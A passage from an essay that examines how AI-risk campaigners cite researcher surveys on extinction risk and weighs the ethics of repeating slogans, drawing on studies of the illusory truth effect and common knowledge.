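AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. The survey asked in three ways about the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. The 5% median that Albergotti cited comes from this survey. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes the researchers as saying that 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%. The share giving at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome was 38%, compared with 48% the year before.

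So "half" is accurate for the most favourable wording and too high for the others. The fall from 48% to 38% does not prove that researchers became less worried, because the second survey covered a wider range of venues. But the new results make it less likely that the 2022 figures came from a small group of unusually worried people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the framing of the extinction questions. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that half of respondents were asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation before extinction. People who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that result is not due to enthusiasts for the subject.

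Grace is more cautious, and says that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading because some respondents wrote about other disasters. She also cites an experiment by other researchers in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they were shown the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". She doubts that this effect would hold up widely. Still, if changing how the question is asked can move an answer that far, the numbers may be weak evidence about the real risk. Gizmodo quotes the researchers behind the 2023 survey as warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

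The line makes a claim about what researchers think and encourages readers to draw a further conclusion about how dangerous AI is. The later survey reasonably supports a version of the claim. It supports the conclusion much less, since many of the new respondents had probably read the same arguments and news as the earlier ones, and none of them could observe the outcome.

The 2023 survey cannot have given anyone a reason to repeat the line earlier that year, because nobody had its results yet. But a careful speaker could have read AI Impacts' page, which gave all three questions and their medians. She could then have said that, in a survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That claim was well supported when the essay appeared, and it still is. People who read the page and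 trusted the survey's design can fairly say that the later results support their judgement, but people who copied the line from the essay were lucky that it turned out to be roughly right.

The claim may still have informed some listeners. Someone who had assumed that almost no researchers worried about extinction would have moved much closer to the truth on hearing "half", even if the best figure was 41%. Grace says the surveys are useful mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody who works on AI is concerned. But a sentence containing both "50 percent" and "10 percent" is easy to misremember, and anyone who came away thinking that researchers see a 50% chance of extinction was left worse informed.

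The website for *If Anyone Builds It* shows why the choice of claims matters even when people quote accurately. Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives the 2022 result as 48% and keeps the phrase "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Its only error is calling the respondents conference "attendees", when AI Impacts had contacted researchers who had published papers. But the page also quotes a remark Hinton made in 2024, so someone was still working on it after the 2023 survey, which asked almost four times as many people the same question and got 38%. The 48% figure is accurate for 2022, but the newer one would give readers a better idea of what researchers think.

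## Repetition as legitimate emphasis

A campaigner with a well-supported claim still has to decide how often to repeat it. Repetition has uses besides making a claim seem truer, but it may still do that as a side effect, so a conscientious campaigner also needs to know what weakens the effect.

### What else repetition does

Most people miss any one appearance of a slogan. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated the headlines in the week of the February 2026 march in London, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it. If people who care enough about AI to march can miss such a prominent story, a passer-by can easily miss a single poster.

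Suppose a commuter has a 10% chance of noticing a poster each time it appears on her route. One appearance reaches 10% of such commuters, ten reach about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty reach about 88%. After twenty appearances, about 61% have noticed the poster at least twice. A campaign cannot reach the people who missed a line without repeating it to people who already noticed it, so wide reach will probably raise perceived truth a little even if nobody intends it.

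Repetition also helps people remember a warning until they can act on it, perhaps by voting months later. ACT Climate Labs' *Repetition breeds credibility. Here's why climate organisations should prioritise it*, a guide for climate campaigners in Britain, claims that people need to hear a message ten times to remember it. This is a practitioners' rule of thumb and can't hold for every message, since rhymes are easier to remember than statistics.

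Repeating a line can also keep an issue in public conversation. ACT Climate Labs gives the example of the Leave campaign's bus, which carried a claim about £350 million a week for the National Health Service before Britain voted to leave the European Union. People kept talking about the figure because comedians joked about it, commentators dissected it and opponents debunked it. ACT Climate Labs hints that this also won the vote, but Leave might have won without the bus. Repeating "Pause AI" could similarly keep reporters asking politicians about a pause, whether or not it convinces anybody.

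Finally, public repetition lets supporters see that other people want the same thing. The political scientist Michael Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, imagines millions of people who would each join a march, but only if a million others did. All of them may stay at home because each expects the others to. To get them out, organisers have to create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the march, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

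In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe illustrates the problem with two friends at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A mutual acquaintance calls to them from the pavement. Each friend values getting off together at 6, staying on at 4 and getting off alone at 0. If one friend hears the call but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other did, getting off is worth at most 0.5 × 6 = 3 to her, so she stays. She would need to be at least two-thirds sure that her friend would get off. If each can see that the other has heard, they can both get off.

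A crowd chanting "Freeze AI now" gives its members this kind of assurance, because they can all hear one another. Chwe uses common knowledge to explain why anthems and ritual speech contain so much repetition. He also describes Eric Arias's experiment in a rural Mexican community, which used an audio soap opera to discourage domestic and other violence against women. The programme had no significant effect on people who listened at home on a CD player, but it changed attitudes when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. The public listeners may also have discussed the programme with their neighbours, so common knowledge might not explain the whole difference.

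People seem to treat public events as common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants stories in which two characters learned of the same event, such as a car crash. Participants judged an endless chain of "he knows that she knows" to be justified 63% of the time when the characters had watched the event in each other's presence, but only 23% of the time when one had learned of it without the other's knowledge. A slogan therefore does more to unite supporters in a public square than on a phone, where each person reads it alone.

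### Would the campaigner still repeat the line?

The four-step argument against slogans alleges that campaigners rely on familiarity. One way to test this is to ask whether a campaigner would still repeat a line if repetition made it no more believable. Many would, but less often. Suppose a campaign would put up 300 posters to get noticed and remembered, but puts up 500 because people tend to believe what they see often. The extra 200 are meant to exploit the illusory truth effect, but they may add little to belief. In the larger experiment by Hassan and Barber, nine exposures produced about 93% of the gain in perceived truth that 27 exposures did. The repetitions needed for emphasis are therefore likely to affect belief more than the extra ones, so a campaigner who repeats a line only for emphasis can still leave listeners surer than they should be.

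At a march in London, the host asked the crowd outside Meta's offices whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and each time they shouted "no!", according to Transformer. Everyone there already agreed, and the chant kept them together and showed them that they agreed. It probably influences bystanders less than a flat assertion would, because Ye and colleagues report that repetition does not reliably make headlines seem truer when they are phrased as questions. They also found no reliable difference between statements that people heard and statements that they read, so shouting a claim has no obvious advantage over printing it.

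Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, instead appealed to the crowd's agreement. He told the marchers that when so many different people "all say the same thing, maybe it's time to listen". Listeners can weigh that argument for themselves. It supports the demand to slow down fairly well, since the marchers' reasons ranged from labour to art to safety. It gives much less support to the claim that AI could cause extinction, because an illustrator who fears for her income, for example, has probably not investigated that claim.

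Where a campaigner keeps a billboard can reveal whether she wants to reach more people or make the line feel familiar. Most commuters who will ever notice a billboard do so within a few weeks, so after that she would reach more new people by moving it to another road than by leaving it where it is. She may still have innocent reasons for leaving it, such as the cost of moving it or a wish to remind people of an approaching vote. ACT Climate Labs recommends that as many people as possible encounter a message as often as possible, which combines the two aims and makes them hard to tell apart.

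An interviewee who answers every question with "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" might also have a good reason. If a broadcaster will air only ten seconds of a recorded interview, repeating the sentence ensures that viewers hear it. She would do this even if repetition had no effect on belief. On live television she has less excuse, though some viewers will have tuned in late. In both cases, though, she avoids questions whose answers would help viewers judge her claim, and we would miss this fault if we asked only why she repeats the sentence. She may also fail to convince anyone, since readers of Koch and Zerback's microcredit interview came to distrust a speaker who kept making the same claim.

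ACT Climate Labs comes closest to admitting, in its guide, that the motive for repetition is to increase belief in a claim. The guide's title recommends repetition because it "breeds credibility", and the text describes the illusory truth effect as a chance for charities to "take power away from misinformation and give it to the facts". The guide relies on experiments by Jiang and colleagues, in which repetition made claims on both sides of the climate debate more believable. ACT Climate Labs treats this result as a reason to repeat the correct side's claims, though it could also be a reason for caution.

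If repetition did not affect belief, the guide would lose its main argument, but some of its advice would still hold because it also recommends repetition for memory and reach. According to the guide, one charity raised awareness and donations by repeating the number of species it had saved. Publishing the aim is more honest than hiding it, although the people who will hear the repeated messages are unlikely to read a guide for campaigners. ACT Climate Labs can at least say that the evidence for climate change is very strong. An AI risk campaign that followed the same advice for a forecast of extinction would have much weaker support for its claim.

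### What weakens the effect

Judging whether a claim is true when first encountering it seems to weaken the illusory truth effect most dependably. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.10 after such a judgement (78 effect sizes), compared with 0.47 after passive reading or listening (73 effect sizes). An unrelated task, such as rating how interesting a statement was, weakened the effect very little, with an average of 0.42 (213 effect sizes). The advantage of judging truth persisted when the researchers adjusted for other differences between studies.

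Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a statement store a mental tag of "true" or "false" with it and sometimes recall the tag later. Consistent with this, people in their second experiment who had judged product claims at the start later gave slightly but significantly lower ratings to claims that had carried an advertising label, while the label made no significant difference for people who had only read the claims. Other kinds of judgement may also reduce the illusory truth effect a little. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compares two earlier studies of headlines, in which the effect was larger after people rated how funny the headlines were than after they rated their willingness to share them. Deciding whether to share a headline probably involves some thought about whether it is true.

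Cues that a statement is false can do more than weaken the effect. The table shows how much truer repeated statements seemed than new ones, and negative numbers mean they seemed less true. Ye and colleagues counted only cues that people received during the exposure phase.

| Cue during the exposure phase | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
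| Wording that casts doubt, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
| Information that the source is unreliable | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Correction straight after the statement | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Correction at a later point | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |
| A label, such as "disputed by fact-checkers" | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |

Most of these groups are very small, and Ye and colleagues call the comparison of cue types exploratory. The average for all 40 effect sizes with a cue of falsity was −0.18, much closer to zero than most of the separate figures, which is another reason to treat those figures as rough.

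The effect of doubtful wording is especially uncertain. *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* reports four studies in which people read statements with qualifiers such as "improbable" or "impossible". Two days later, they rated those statements as more likely to be true than new ones. Three more studies suggested that this did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers. The delay may explain some of the conflicting results, because the protection people get from judging whether a statement is true also seems to fade after about two days.

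General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. The average effect was 0.34 with a warning at the initial exposure and 0.44 without one. Warnings just before the test made even less difference (0.38 against 0.37). An earlier study by Jalbert and colleagues, though, found that a warning helped when people received it before reading the statements. For 162 of the 366 effect sizes, Ye and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had warned participants at the initial exposure, so warnings may work better than the averages suggest.

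Changing the words does not avoid the effect either. The average effect size was 0.63 for paraphrased statements and 0.36 for identical ones, though the difference was not significant and only 16 effect sizes involved paraphrase. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) point to findings that merely encountering a topic, such as a hen's body temperature, can make people readier to accept a specific statement about it later, even if they had not seen that statement before. A campaigner who rewrites her slogan every week therefore does not protect her listeners' judgement by doing so.

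A visible measure of popularity does not replace familiarity either. In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) showed 165 people trivia formatted as Instagram posts, with like counts for about half of the participants. Repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by about seven, and showing like counts did not change this. Low counts made statements less believable, mainly when the statements were new. The researchers chose difficult trivia that had produced the effect before, so seven is probably much too high for slogans.

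### How to repeat a claim, and what it costs

Because the first exposure matters so much, it is the best time to present the argument. A leaflet could explain the argument about unintended goals before giving the slogan "If anyone builds it, everyone dies". This would let readers examine the reasoning before the slogan became familiar. However, fewer people read long texts. Suppose 10,000 people would read a poster with only the six-word slogan, and 3,000 would read one that also gave the argument. If one in fifty readers of the slogan looked up the argument, only 200 people would see it. To match the longer poster, 30% would have to look it up.

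Campaigners should also keep their qualifications, even though the evidence is mixed on whether listeners retain them. The qualifiers in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* cast doubt on whole statements, whereas a campaign's qualifications usually narrow a claim that the campaign accepts. "If anyone builds it with today's methods, everyone dies" is closer than the book's title to what Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but the three extra words spoil the rhythm, and a headline writer might well cut them. A qualification is harder to cut when the sentence depends on it. A reporter can easily drop "more than" from "more than 10%", but would have to rewrite "The people building AI say it could kill us all" to remove "say" or "could".

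Naming the campaign on every poster and post takes little space and lets people count its messages as one source, though it probably won't do much to reduce belief in them. Naming the source of the evidence takes more room but lets people check it. "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical estimate was 5% or 10%" is easier to look up than "experts warn". The main drawback is that some people will dismiss a good argument because they dislike the group making it.

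The best-supported practice is to invite people to check the claim. A poster could print it, ask "Do you think this is true?" and link to the argument and a serious criticism of it. In experiments, making this judgement nearly removed the effect. But passers-by can ignore the question, which participants had to answer. Some campaigners will also worry that asking makes them sound unsure, and some readers will decide that the claim is false. Since the protection is short-lived, the invitation should appear each time the claim does.

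These practices suit a leaflet or a website better than a chant. A campaign can avoid some of the drawbacks of repetition by repeating only its demand and arguing for its forecast, so that marchers shout "Freeze AI now" while a speaker or a web page explains the danger. Repeating a demand cannot make it seem truer, though it might still make the danger behind it more believable. The Tour de France experiment in *Illusory implications* suggests this possibility, but it used statements, not demands.

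### When opponents repeat their slogans too

Campaigners may reply that their opponents will not adopt any of these practices, so restraint would give those opponents an advantage. ACT Climate Labs makes this case about climate change. Because people who deny climate change constantly repeat their claims, its guide urges campaigners to state the facts "loud, proud and often".

Pointing out that opponents also use manipulative repetition is a weak defence of it, because it harms the judgement of listeners, not opponents. A shop cannot excuse overcharging its customers by pointing out that the shop next door does the same. The defence is more persuasive if the campaigner is trying to undo a distortion that somebody else caused. Someone who has heard 27 times that AI companies have everything under control, and has never heard a warning, may be badly placed to judge between the two.

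Hassan and Barber's results give a rough idea of how much repetition this would justify. If people rated both claims as they rated the trivia statements in the study, the reassurance would average 4.87 on the six-point scale after 27 hearings, and a warning heard once would average 4.26. After nine hearings the warning would reach 4.78, which nearly closes the gap. A campaigner who only wants to restore the balance therefore doesn't need to repeat her claim as often as her opponents repeat theirs. The calculation is only an illustration, because the trivia statements did not contradict one another, and people may respond differently to rival claims. It also assumes that the two claims deserve equal belief, which depends on the evidence for each.

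An activist can also correct what her opponents say. ACT Climate Labs advises against debunking, arguing that repeating a false claim makes it more credible even when the speaker refutes it. Ye and colleagues think this danger is smaller than people once feared, and that corrections can work without strengthening belief in the original claim. The corrections behind their figures came mostly from researchers whom participants had good reason to trust, and an activist who contradicts an AI company will have less authority. But a correction, unlike her own slogan, gives listeners a reason they can remember the next time they hear the company's claim.

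AI companies use a similar defence when they say they cannot slow down because their rivals would not. The marchers in San Francisco answered it by asking each company to promise to pause if all the others did. Campaigners could make the same kind of promise about their slogans. They have less excuse for waiting than the companies do, because a company that pauses alone might lose its lead, while a campaign would need only a little poster space to print its name and an invitation to check.
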